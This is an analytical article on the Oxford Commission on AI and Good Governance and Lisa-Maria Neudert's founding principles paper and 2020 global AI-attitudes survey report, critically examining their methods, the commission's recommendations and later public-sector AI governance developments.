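# Lisa-Maria Neudert and the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, 2020–2021

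## The commission, Neudert's role and its four principles (July 2020)

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (OxCAIGG) was a project of the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department for the social science of the internet. From July 2020 to December 2021, its members worked on how governments, especially democratic ones, should buy and use artificial intelligence. Lisa-Maria Neudert was the commission's Secretary. In 2020 she was a doctoral researcher at the institute and a member of the Computational Propaganda Project, a research group on political manipulation online. She studied how governments and social media platforms try to control disinformation.

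The university launched the commission on 28 July 2020 for a term of eighteen months. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020), lists nine commissioners, with Philip Howard, the institute's director, as chair. Tom Fletcher and Julian King were former British diplomats, and King had also been a European Commissioner. Wendy Hall, Safiya Noble and Weixing Shen were professors in Southampton, Los Angeles and Beijing. Yuichiro Anzai advised the Japanese government on AI strategy, Howard Rosen was a solicitor, and Joanna Shields, a former UK minister for internet safety, ran the company BenevolentAI. The commission's final report, *AI in the Public Service* (2021), lists a tenth commissioner, Rumman Chowdhury, who led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter. The Ford Foundation and Open Society funded the launch.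 By the end, the Adessium Foundation, Civitates and Luminate were also funders.

The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance's profile, *Lisa-Maria Neudert*, gives her title as "Secretary to the Commission and Project Lead" but does not describe her duties. The final report thanks Flora Seddon for coordinating the commission's activities. Neudert wrote the founding paper with Howard and was first author of *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020), in which she, Aleksi Knuutila and Howard analysed an international poll on whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people.

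### Public-service AI and automated decisions

The founding paper, *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (Neudert and Howard, 2020), came out on the day of the launch. It covers public-service AI, meaning systems that governments and public agencies use to deliver services or make decisions, and maps fourteen areas of use, from hospital triage to traffic prediction. The hardest cases involve automated decision-making, in which software wholly or partly makes decisions about people. The paper's examples include parole, child welfare and social benefits.

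Because of the word "partly", a parole board that reads a computer's risk score and then makes up its own mind is still using an automated system in this sense. Canada's federal government takes the same approach. According to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision.

Neudert and Howard saw these systems as the latest step in a longer shift in who in government has discretion over individual cases. Local officials at "street level" once held it, then centralised national offices did, and it may now move to the "algorithm level". Officials could be worse off if they cannot follow the reasoning behind a result, or better off if their job becomes checking and overruling the machine. The risks to citizens are clearer. A person may receive an arbitrary decision and have no workable way to contest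 it. Software may disadvantage groups that anti-discrimination law does not protect. When something goes wrong, it may be hard to say which official or firm is responsible.

Neudert and Howard judge all this by the standard of good governance, which they define as the ability of public agencies to provide for the public good efficiently, effectively and sustainably. The four principles are the conditions they believe must be met before AI serves that end.

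### The four principles

Suppose a city welfare office wants to buy software that scores benefit claims for fraud risk, so that its investigators can start with the highest-scoring claims.

*Inclusive design* comes first because AI systems reproduce bias when their training data leave some groups out or record past injustice. Neudert and Howard give the example of an algorithm that sets lower credit limits for women because lenders used to favour men. They also point out that the suppliers are a handful of powerful, US-centred companies whose leaders are mostly white and male. They want agencies to let the public see how a system is designed, and to review data sets and correct any flaws.

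The welfare office's training data would be its own past investigations. If investigators used to check single mothers more often than other claimants, they will have found more fraud among single mothers, and the software will learn to flag them. Something close to this happened in Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm there that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and that targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The office should also talk to claimants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study in which people who do not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for a realistic estimate. A survey of the general public would therefore mislead the office about the people it serves. Neudert and Howard leave open how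 policy should guide the use of public and private data, and do not say how large a difference between groups is too large.

The second principle, *informed procurement*, covers the purchase of AI systems. Many agencies, especially local ones, do not know how to judge AI, so consultancies and IT firms can sell them unsuitable products. The algorithms are often trade secrets, which makes them harder to check. Neudert and Howard say an agency should not buy a system until it has a "full understanding" of where the data came from, what the model's outputs are, and how the supplying firm is governed. The welfare office would have to find out whether the vendor trained the software on another city's claimants, and whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a resemblance to old cases.

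Taken literally, that standard would prevent most purchases. Neudert and Howard themselves say that complex technologies are extremely difficult to evaluate and that many governments lack the expertise. They leave the question of how to give public administrations the necessary skills for later, and until someone answers it, the principle is more an aspiration than a rule an office could follow.

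*Purposeful implementation* deals with what happens after delivery. An agency can buy a sound tool and still fail with it if nobody trains the staff, connects it to existing systems or adapts the way decisions are made. Neudert and Howard also want governments to ask whether AI belongs in a given policy area at all. In the welfare office, managers would need to decide whether a high score leads to a home visit, a delayed payment or just a second reading of the file, and what happens when an officer disagrees with the score. An officer with hundreds of flagged files and little time will probably go along with the software, which makes the human check a formality. The largest question in the framework is when software may act alone and when a person must be involved. Neudert and Howard do not answer it, but note that there was little evidence comparing AI-based decisions with human ones.

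*Persistent accountability* is the principle with the most concrete suggestions. Neudert and Howard worry about the "black box", a system whose results nobody can explain, and the problem grows over time because suppliers keep changing their products. They propose regular evaluation, external audits and logs of the system's activity. They also suggest tiers of explanation, so that any official who operates a tool understands its basic functions and government specialists understand it in depth. Suppliers should have to disclose updates, major bug fixes and security breaches. The welfare office would record every score and the reasons for it, and would periodically check how many flagged claims were fraudulent and whether the flags fell more heavily on some groups. Neudert and Howard don't specify what such an audit should measure or how.

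Within weeks, this last principle faced a test when the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, had used to set A-level grades caused a public uproar in August 2020. King brought up the case in an interview for the Portulans Institute's *Better Governance for Disruptive Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Drawing on an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Hall chaired, the interviewer wrote that the system's accuracy was poor even though Ofqual had developed it fairly openly and with some accountability.

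### The argument from COVID-19

Neudert and Howard wrote during the first months of the pandemic and used it to explain why governments should not delay the rules. In an emergency, the need for AI can suddenly become urgent, as it did with contact-tracing apps and outbreak modelling. Democracies write rules slowly, and a government that has none when a crisis comes must either adopt tools it cannot properly judge or go without them. They add that governments less concerned with privacy, surveillance and data protection had used AI against COVID-19 "with some success", and that authoritarian regimes were already benefiting from AI while democracies were held up by procedure.

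That comparison is the weak part of their argument, because they name no such government and cite no evidence for the success, which could mean fewer infections or merely faster deployment. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. If crises push agencies to buy quickly, governments should write procurement rules before a crisis, whatever other countries do. The founding paper also cites Howard and Neudert's 2020 article for the technology site TechCrunch, "AI can battle coronavirus, but privacy shouldn't be a casualty", on the gaps that the pandemic revealed in governments' ability to use new technology.

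### Questions without thresholds

The discussions of the four principles end in thirteen questions and contain no test that a system could pass or fail. An official who read the paper in 2020 would have known what to worry about, but could not have used it to decide whether the fraud software was acceptable. Much of the field has the same problem. *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a systematic review from the Finnish research centre VTT, found that ethical principles for AI are poorly operationalised, and that agencies need a form they can apply rather than more principles. The commission's labels were also loose. In the chapter on principles in its final report, procurement must be "transparent" and implementation must be "informed", so "informed" has moved from procurement to implementation and "purposeful" has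 been dropped.

A more exact approach already existed. Canada had its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates to 1 April 2019. Neudert and Howard do not cite it. Federal departments must fill in a questionnaire, and its current form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The score as a percentage of the maximum puts the system in one of four levels:

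| Level | Impact | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department takes 15% off the risk score. If the fraud software scored 90 out of 169 for risk, or 53%, it would be at Level III. With 62 or more points for safeguards, its score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and it would drop to Level II. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* refers departments to an appendix for when they must allow human intervention, a question that Neudert and Howard left open under purposeful implementation.

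Numerical scoring also has problems. The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. On a risk question, a department that never found out where its supplier's data came from can therefore score lower than one that asked and got a worrying reply. The principle of informed procurement is meant to address this ignorance, so the commission's vaguer framework is the better guide here.

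Amsterdam developed a system called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it used 15 data points, the city analysed it for bias, and an employee checked its results. These measures meet much of what the four principles require. The city revised the system after tests showed bias, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, and the city scrapped it. The Pulitzer Center describes officials who had followed emerging best practices and still found the system neither fair nor effective. Continued evaluation caught the failure before full adoption, which counts in favour of persistent accountability. But the city had to decide what counted as unfair, and the founding paper gives no guidance on that.

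Neudert and Howard anticipated the charge of vagueness by calling the paper a "thinkpiece" and a starting point, and by presenting its questions as the commission's agenda for the next eighteen months. King gave another reason to avoid a single fixed test, telling the Portulans Institute that accountability needed flexible models suited to their context. This seems a fair defence of the missing thresholds in a paper published on a commission's first day. It is a weaker defence of Howard's statement in the foreword that the guidelines for integrating AI and good governance "have yet to be set", since Canada had set some the year before.

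Neudert and Howard also cited no survey to support the agenda's premise that there were "strong public concerns and fears" about how governments would use AI. Ten weeks later, Neudert and her co-authors published poll data from 142 countries, but the poll had asked about AI's effect on people in general, not about its use by governments.

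## The October 2020 report on global attitudes to AI

The data came from the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Gallup carried out for a London safety charity. Gallup interviewed 154,195 people in 142 countries and territories between May 2019 and January 2020. Neudert and colleagues did not help design the poll or collect the data. They took its one question about AI's effect on people and compared the answers across regions, countries and occupations. They reported percentages and did not use a statistical model to explain the differences.

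### Samples, weights and margins of error

Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019), the charity that funded the poll, explains the method in an appendix. Gallup drew a random sample of people aged 15 and over in each country. Interviewers telephoned where at least 80% of the population had a phone or where phone surveys were customary, and went door to door elsewhere. Door-to-door interviewers started from a preset address, turned right and tried every third household. At each one, a computer or a printed grid picked one member of the household at random.

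Most countries had about 1,000 interviews, but China had 3,709, India 3,377 and Russia 2,168. Jamaica had 501, although Neudert and colleagues write that every country had at least 1,000. Interviewing in Jamaica also continued into February 2020, a month after the end date they give.

Gallup then weighted the answers within each country. It gave more weight to people in large households, who had a smaller chance of being selected, and adjusted the sample to match the population by gender, age and, where possible, education. For regional averages, Neudert and colleagues also weighted each country's result by its population. If 10% of people expect harm in a country of 90 million and 40% do in a neighbour of 10 million, the weighted average is 13%, compared with a simple average of 25%.

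The median response rate was 6% in North America and 7% in Northern and Western Europe, but 80% in Middle and Western Africa. Weighting can correct for too few young people in a sample, but not for a difference in attitude between those who answer and those who hang up. If Americans who are wary of technology are also wary of pollsters, the American figures understate that wariness. This is hard to check because Gallup doesn't publish response rates for single countries.

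Sampling error is easier to quantify. Neudert and colleagues give the standard formula for a 95% margin of error:

MOE = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of people giving a particular answer and n is the number of interviews. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the square root is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

That figure assumes a simple random sample, which Gallup did not have. Allowing for the uneven weights, Lloyd's Register Foundation puts the margin at 3.9 points for the United States, 1.9 for China and 5.4 for Jamaica. These margins still understate the error in door-to-door surveys, where interviews come in clusters of eight or ten neighbours who may think alike. In the appendix's worked example, clustering nearly doubles the variance, which would raise a margin of 3.5 points to almost 5.

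The comparisons below use a net score, the percentage answering "mostly help" minus the percentage answering "mostly harm". Its margin of error is wider than that of either percentage alone, because a person who switches from one answer to the other changes both percentages. If 40% of 1,000 people give each answer, the margin is about 5.5 points, even in a simple random sample.

### The wording of the question

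The full report on the poll by Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) includes the questionnaire. Interviewers asked people whether they thought each item on a list would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country" "in the next 20 years", and added, "If you don't have an opinion about this, please just say so." Genetically modified food was first on the list, nuclear power was second, and AI was third, described as "Machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence".

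Interviewers did not define these terms. If respondents asked what the words meant, interviewers told them to go by their own understanding, so one person may have pictured a factory robot and another a film android. The survey's other questions could also have affected the answers. Earlier ones asked about dangers in daily life, and the Foundation chose the three technologies partly because they provoke strong emotions. Someone who has just been thinking about reactor accidents may be more likely to expect harm from AI, though the poll offers no way to measure this.

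The other two items give a benchmark for AI. Worldwide, 48% expected genetically modified food to do mostly harm, and only 21% expected it to help. For nuclear power, 40% expected it to help and 29% expected it to harm. The figures for AI were almost the same as for nuclear power, at 41% and 30%.

Neudert and colleagues list three possible answers, "mostly harm", "mostly help" and "neither", but the questionnaire also has separate codes for having no opinion, not knowing and refusing to answer. Their tables have no column for "no opinion", yet the columns add up to about 100%, so people with no opinion must be counted in another column. In the North American row, the "Do not know" figure is 0%, so unless almost no one there chose the no-opinion option, those who did are in the 12% under "Neither".

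The 2021 poll supports this reading. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the same separate codes for that year, and Lloyd's Register Foundation (2024) reports that 22% had no opinion and 8% did not know, leaving only about 3% for "neither" and refusals together. The "Neither" column for 2019 therefore probably consists mostly of people with no opinion, rather than people who believe AI will do as much good as harm. The net scores don't depend on how this column is interpreted.

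### Results by region

The regional percentages come from Neudert and colleagues, with net scores added. They give no row for Australia and New Zealand, although the poll covered both.

| Region | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Neither (%) | Do not know (%) | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 | 49 | 19 | 6 | −23 |
| North America | 41 | 47 | 12 | 0 | −6 |
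| Europe | 38 | 43 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| South Asia | 31 | 33 | 17 | 19 | −2 |
| Central Asia | 36 | 34 | 17 | 13 | +2 |
| Middle East | 38 | 33 | 19 | 10 | +5 |
| Africa | 41 | 31 | 16 | 12 | +10 |
| Southeast Asia | 37 | 25 | 21 | 17 | +12 |
| East Asia | 59 | 11 | 12 | 18 | +48 |

The report found that 40% of people worldwide expected AI to help and 30% expected it to harm, a net score of +10. (The Foundation's figure for help is 41%, perhaps because it weighted by the population aged 15 and over.) The report concludes that people globally are concerned about the risks of AI and that sentiment is "ambivalent at best". This is gloomier than its numbers, since more people expected help than harm in five of the nine regions.

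China was the most optimistic country the report singles out, with 59% expecting AI to help and 9% expecting harm. Gallup left out Xinjiang and Tibet, about 5% of the population, but even if everyone there had expected harm, the national figure would have been only about 14%. Belgium was at the other extreme in Europe, with more than half expecting harm. Its exact rank is uncertain because the survey there had 1,000 interviews and a margin of error of 3.5 points. Spain, Portugal and Greece were also sceptical. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives 51% for harm and 37% for help in Southern Europe, a net score of −14, so the rest of Europe must have been closer to an even split than the −5 in the table for Europe as a whole.

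The summary by Neudert and colleagues opens with "regional and East-West divides". The share of people expecting harm does divide this way, at 43% to 49% in Europe and the Americas and 34% or lower everywhere else. The share expecting help does not, and North Americans were more likely to expect help than people in Southeast, Central or South Asia. North Americans could be more likely to expect both harm and help because more of them took a side (88%, against 62% in Southeast Asia), so part of the gap in pessimism comes from differences in how many people had an opinion. Among people who took a side, 53% expected harm in North America and Europe, and 52% in South Asia.

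The net scores also fit the East–West label poorly. Seven of the nine regions score between −6 and +12, while Latin America scores far lower and East Asia far higher. The "East" in the divide is largely East Asia, and that region's average largely reflects China, where about seven in eight people in the six countries and territories Gallup surveyed there live.

But China's neighbours were also optimistic. The figure for harm was 9% in China and 11% across the region, so the other countries must average roughly 25%. A similar calculation gives them about 59% for help. Rounding could move either estimate by around 8 points, but their net score would still be higher than that of any region outside East Asia.

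The report is inconsistent about South Asia. In the findings, Neudert and colleagues correctly describe opinion there as roughly even, as 33% of respondents expected harm from AI and 31% expected help. But in the conclusion they write that respondents in "South and East Asia" are much more likely to see AI as beneficial. The two-point lean towards harm is too small to rely on. Most South Asians live in India, and with answers split like these, the gap between harm and help in India's 3,377 interviews has a margin of error of about 3 points.

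*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a later paper on public perceptions of AI, cites Neudert and colleagues, together with the Foundation, for the broad contrast between more favourable views in Asia and less favourable ones in Western countries.

### Occupation, age and gender

Neudert and colleagues also compared answers by gender, education, income, working hours and attitude to risk, but published figures only for regions and occupations:

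| Occupation | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Neither (%) | Do not know (%) | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction or manufacturing worker | 35 | 42 | 17 | 7 | −7 |
| Hired service worker | 35 | 41 | 17 | 7 | −6 |
| Business owner with employees | 37 | 40 | 15 | 8 | −3 |
| Small trader or self-employed, no employees | 35 | 37 | 17 | 11 | −2 |
| Clerical, sales or office worker | 43 | 39 | 14 | 3 | +4 |
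| Professional | 44 | 39 | 14 | 3 | +5 |
| Farmer, fisher or other agricultural worker | 38 | 28 | 17 | 17 | +10 |
| Executive or official, business or government | 47 | 36 | 15 | 3 | +11 |

They present this mainly as a contrast between white-collar workers, who expect to gain, and manual and service workers, whose industries have a long history of automation. Farmers do not fit this pattern, since their net score is only one point below that of executives. Among those who took a side, 58% of farmers and 57% of executives expected AI to mostly help. Executives have the highest "mostly help" figure partly because so few of them had no view.

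Geography may account for much of this. The table pools people from 142 countries, and farmers are more common in Africa and Asia, where answers were often more favourable than in Europe or the Americas. Neudert and colleagues did not publish a comparison of occupations within each country, which would be needed to separate the effect of occupation from that of geography. The figures for factory workers have the same weakness, so automation is a plausible but untested explanation.

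Lloyd's Register Foundation published results by age and gender. Among women, 42% of those aged 15 to 29 expected AI to help, against 28% of those aged 65 and over. The share expecting harm was 31% in both groups, while the share without an opinion rose from 27% among the younger women to 41% among the older. Older men were slightly less likely than young men to expect harm, at 25% against 30%. The share expecting AI to help was almost the same in high-income countries (44%) and low-income countries (45%).

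### From help or harm to trust in government

The question was not about trust or government. Someone may expect AI to help the country through better medicine and still object when a welfare office uses it to score their claim. Someone else may answer "mostly harm" because they expect AI to destroy jobs, but have no complaint about the tax office using it to catch errors. The share of North Americans who distrust AI in public services could therefore be higher or lower than the 47% who expected harm, and the poll doesn't show which.

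Much of the presentation blurred what the survey question had asked. Neudert and colleagues headed their tables "Global Risk Perception of AI Decision Making", although the question mentioned decisions only to describe what the machines can do. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020), went further and said that almost half of North Americans were "worried about use of AI in public life".

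Irish Tech News' *Oxford Internet Institute* repeated the release's "public life" wording. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) was more careful and quoted the question people had answered, though it too introduced the results as opinions on using AI in decision-making. Analytics India Magazine's *The World Seems To Be Divided On AI* gave the sample size as "over 54,000", which was 100,000 too low.

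Neudert and her colleagues argue that a public agency with a good case for an AI system, such as lower costs or better results, may still fail to introduce it if the public is against it. Each serious failure also makes people less willing to accept the next system. Agencies therefore have to meet the four principles of the founding paper and also persuade citizens that the benefits outweigh the risks. Neudert made the same point in the press release. She and her co-authors conclude from the poll that agencies in many countries will struggle to persuade people that machine learning is worth the investment.

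The argument that public confidence matters is reasonable, and the uproar over England's A-level algorithm two months earlier fits it. But people were angry about one system and the grades it had given to particular students. A general expectation about the next 20 years may be a poor guide to such reactions. To support its conclusion, the report needed a question about a specific public use, such as whether people would accept software that helps decide on benefit claims.

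They acknowledge some of these limits. They write that the poll had only a few questions about technology, and that further research would have to explain the differences between countries, which might come from the technology people live with or from cultural and social institutions.

Lloyd's Register Foundation compared each country's answers on AI with that country's score on an index of trust in scientists, a comparison Neudert and colleagues do not discuss. The index runs from 1 to 4 and comes from the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey of attitudes to science. More people expected AI to do harm in countries where trust in scientists was lower, and the Foundation calls the relationship strong. If scepticism about AI is partly scepticism about science in general, better procurement rules for AI may do little to change it. But this pattern across countries doesn't show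 that the individuals who distrust scientists are the ones who expect harm, and trust in scientists is different from trust in the agencies that would use AI.

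## From public doubt to recommendations: the final report of December 2021

The commission published its final report, *AI in the Public Service*, under its own name in December 2021, and the commissioners signed the foreword. Neudert was the Secretary, not a commissioner, so she should not be credited with the recommendations. Her contribution was the two papers that the commission built on.

In its final report, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance used the survey paper as evidence of public doubt. Its summary of that paper gave the share of people expecting harm in five regions but left out the worldwide result, in which more people expected help than harm. The Commission then concluded that "public trust in AI is contested". The research behind this conclusion was mainly a poll question that did not mention trust, since none of the other papers the Commission summarised was a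 survey of public opinion.

The commissioners described the four principles as the basis of their work, but they changed the substance as well as the labels. Neudert and Howard had wanted the public to see how systems are designed. In the final report's chapter on principles, the commissioners asked instead for the experience of "public sector experts". They also replaced the "full understanding" that agencies were supposed to have before buying a system with an assessment of risks and benefits, which an office could actually carry out. The switch to "transparent" procurement and "informed" implementation may only be loose drafting, since the executive summary keeps the 2020 wording.

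The commission's other papers covered smart-city projects in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore; AI in UK local government; Kenya's technology policy; European exports of surveillance systems; and technical standards in the EU's draft AI law. Much of the case for training officials came from the papers on smart cities and local government, which described agencies that struggled to assess AI projects and had less bargaining power than large suppliers.

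### A scientific body modelled on the IPCC

The commission's first recommendation was to create two international bodies. One would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments. It would organise the peer review of research on auditing AI, establish where researchers agree about the effects of public-service AI, and evaluate the policies of member states. The commission thought this body would matter most to governments without their own experts. A welfare office, for example, could look up which audits detect bias in fraud-scoring software instead of relying on the vendor's claims.

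The UN now has a body of this general kind. Governments promised it in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the 2024 Summit of the Future, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Oxford commission had suggested the same summit, then planned for 2023, as a "launch pad" for collaboration, but this does not show that it influenced the UN. Leila Minkara, on the website of the UN Information Center in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's own High-Level Advisory Body.

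According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026), the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Inquirer reported US objections that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies and that the selection had not been transparent.

The panel's remit differs from the one the commission had in mind. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets a remit that covers all non-military AI and includes a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual summary of existing research. It does not include evaluating national policies or preparing certification. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including security, human rights and the economy (United Nations, 2026). None is devoted to public administration, although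 one covers "management, governance & reliability". The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The AI panel also differs from the IPCC in its relationship with governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains that governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and that a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and is meant to be independent of governments. Annual reporting suits AI better but leaves less time for review. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Oweke was not a neutral observer, because he had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to have a larger role.

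The panel may not be permanent. The Assembly can decide whether to continue its mandate during the session that opens in September 2027.

### A tribunal that both sides must accept

The other international body would be an arbitral tribunal, a panel of judges whose decisions bind parties that have agreed to this beforehand, by contract or public declaration. Suppose the welfare office finds that its fraud software flags too many single mothers, and the vendor refuses to hand over the training data. If both had opted in, either could take the dispute to the tribunal. Outside groups with relevant knowledge could submit evidence. The judges would apply standards that the scientific body had presumably suggested.

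The vendor would give up the right to take the dispute to another court, and the government would waive sovereign immunity, which normally protects a state from lawsuits. The winner could then enforce the decision through national courts under the New York Convention of 1958, which the commission noted had 168 member countries.

The commissioners expected such a tribunal to work faster than legislation and to understand the technology better than most national courts. They cited the Court of Arbitration for Sport as a precedent. But athletes generally have to accept that court if they want to compete, while a software company that expects to lose has no such reason to opt in. Governments could give companies a reason by requiring them to accept the tribunal in purchasing contracts. The commission's wording, "contractual or declaratory", allows for such a clause but doesn't require it.

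It is also unclear how the tribunal would help the people a system makes decisions about. The commission wanted it to settle disputes involving the "subjects" of AI systems, but described only the public and private sectors opting in. A mother whose benefit has stopped, for example, has no contract with the vendor. Unless the government's declaration gave her the right to bring a case, she would have to depend on someone else to bring one.

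The UN has not set up anything like this. Alongside the scientific panel, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and other groups exchange views and two co-chairs write a summary. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has the power to settle disputes. The commission had left the tribunal's costs, leadership and location to a feasibility study. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance* (2021), the press release for the final report, lists that study as the first of the next steps.

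### Training and toolkits for officials

The commission's second recommendation was that national governments train their officials. Because training is slow and expensive, it proposed interim toolkits with best practices, simple decision matrices and a store of knowledge that every department could use. Public agencies would lead on design, procurement and implementation, but they could leave certification and much of the checking to third parties working under public guidelines.

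The founding paper had left open how to give administrations the skills to judge AI, and the final report answers this only in outline. It contains no decision matrix, so officials still had none to use.

Some governments have since produced guidance. In *Government Departments*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the UK technology minister Ian Murray (2026) cited the AI Playbook for Government, which gives public bodies technical advice on using AI responsibly. The commission wanted officials to be better at judging vendors' claims, and the existence of a playbook doesn't show that they are.

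### Would education raise trust?

The third recommendation is the most closely connected to the survey. The commission warned that a lack of trust, which it blamed partly on negative narratives and misinformation, could become a "critical barrier" to public-service AI. It wanted governments to spend substantial sums on campaigns about uses such as early diagnosis and traffic management. The campaigns were also meant to acknowledge valid concerns.

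The plan assumes that people worry because they know too little about AI or have heard the wrong things. The poll can't show this because it didn't measure what people knew, and its results fit more than one explanation. Professionals and executives were more hopeful than factory workers. That could be because education reduces worry, but they may also have more to gain from AI. North Americans were more likely than East Asians to take a side, but also far more likely to expect harm. Neudert and colleagues had called for research to explain such differences, but fourteen months later the commission proposed a remedy without that research.

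Later studies give little reason to expect that teaching people about AI will make them trust it more. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), which draws together earlier research, reports that AI literacy tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings are hidden, while seeing a practical benefit makes people rely on AI more. In one study it describes, people with better general digital skills trusted medical AI more, but those who knew more about AI specifically trusted it less because they were more aware of the risks.

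*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested the effect of teaching directly. In the experiment, 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training, while a control group of 133 did a different exercise. The first group ended with higher AI literacy scores, averaging 55.2 against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the first and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, so the extra literacy seems to have made little difference to trust. Both exercises discussed the limitations of AI, which may explain the declines.

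In a study closer to the commission's subject, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in the UK short descriptions of public services involving tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some versions human officials provided the service, and in others AI was involved. Descriptions that stressed the efficiency of AI raised trust in government but made people feel that citizens had less control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when descriptions instead mentioned that nobody can properly assess the system's decisions, that the government can no longer manage without it, or that citizens have no way to challenge it.

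An advertisement about faster tax refunds might therefore raise trust, at least for a while. A campaign that was also honest about the risks, as the commission wanted, could lower it. The experiment measured reactions to brief descriptions in one country, so it doesn't show what years of public education would do. But the four principles are meant to reduce the same risks that lowered trust, which suggests fixing the systems before advertising them.

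The commission wrote that public trust is "only desirable when technical systems are indeed trustworthy". By that standard, a campaign succeeds if people come to trust good systems and distrust bad ones, and a general rise in trust could be a failure. The commissioners seem to forget this elsewhere in the report, where they write that any sense that machine learning is costly or undermines equity will create "unnecessary roadblocks". But if the welfare office's software does single out mothers unfairly, people are right to oppose it.

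### Public registers

People need to know which AI systems their government uses before they can tell good ones from bad. The commission proposed notices on government websites, public lists of systems and suppliers, and eventually an international database.

The UK had already published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, a month before the commission's final report. The standard is a template in which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The Open Government Partnership traces it to a commitment in the UK's national action plan for 2021–2023. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, the standard became mandatory for central government in 2025, and departments and other bodies had published 125 records by spring 2026.

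Murray told Parliament that the requirement is government policy, not law. The government enforces it through spending controls. Before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This puts pressure on departments when they buy a tool, which is also when they should ask their questions, according to the founding paper.

It is hard to say how complete the register is. The Government Digital Service, which runs it, says departments have published records for every tool they had identified as within scope by March 2025, and that this gives a "full picture". Two months after that work finished, Murray said no single mechanism counts all the AI tools in use. The UK government also allows bodies to withhold information that might help people game a process, an exemption that a welfare office could well want for its fraud software.

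It is unclear whether registers increase trust. The Open Government Partnership reports that research for the UK standard found that the public may not actively look for such information. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated the records' effect on public trust, but its online roadmap gives no results. *Latent transparency and trust in government* describes two American experiments on a related question, in which reminding people of their right to government information either had no effect on their trust in agencies or slightly lowered it.

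Registers may be more useful for their effect on the public bodies that fill them in. In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) found that these bodies disclose selectively and that watchdogs do not find the registers useful, but that having to complete them may make the bodies more careful. That effect depends on how seriously they take the task. Since February 2025, Australia has required its federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but researchers cited in ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) found that many of the statements were hard to locate or uninformative.

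The EU's AI Act is stricter because it legally requires companies to register systems for high-risk uses, such as policing and schools, in an EU database before switching them on. In June 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which, according to the European Parliament, simplifies the database entries. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that companies must still register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by declaring a product harmless.

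The starting date for registration is unclear. An article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre suggests that it has been delayed to the second half of 2027. But the package did not postpone a separate article of the Act that requires companies to register, so they may have had to register since 2 August 2026.

### Certification

The public can learn from a register that a system exists, and often what it is for, but someone still has to check whether it works. The commission proposed a global certification system that would test AI systems for safety and quality, keep validating them after their introduction, and maintain a public record of those that fell short. It argued that this need not discourage innovation, since auditors already certify financial trading software and video gambling machines.

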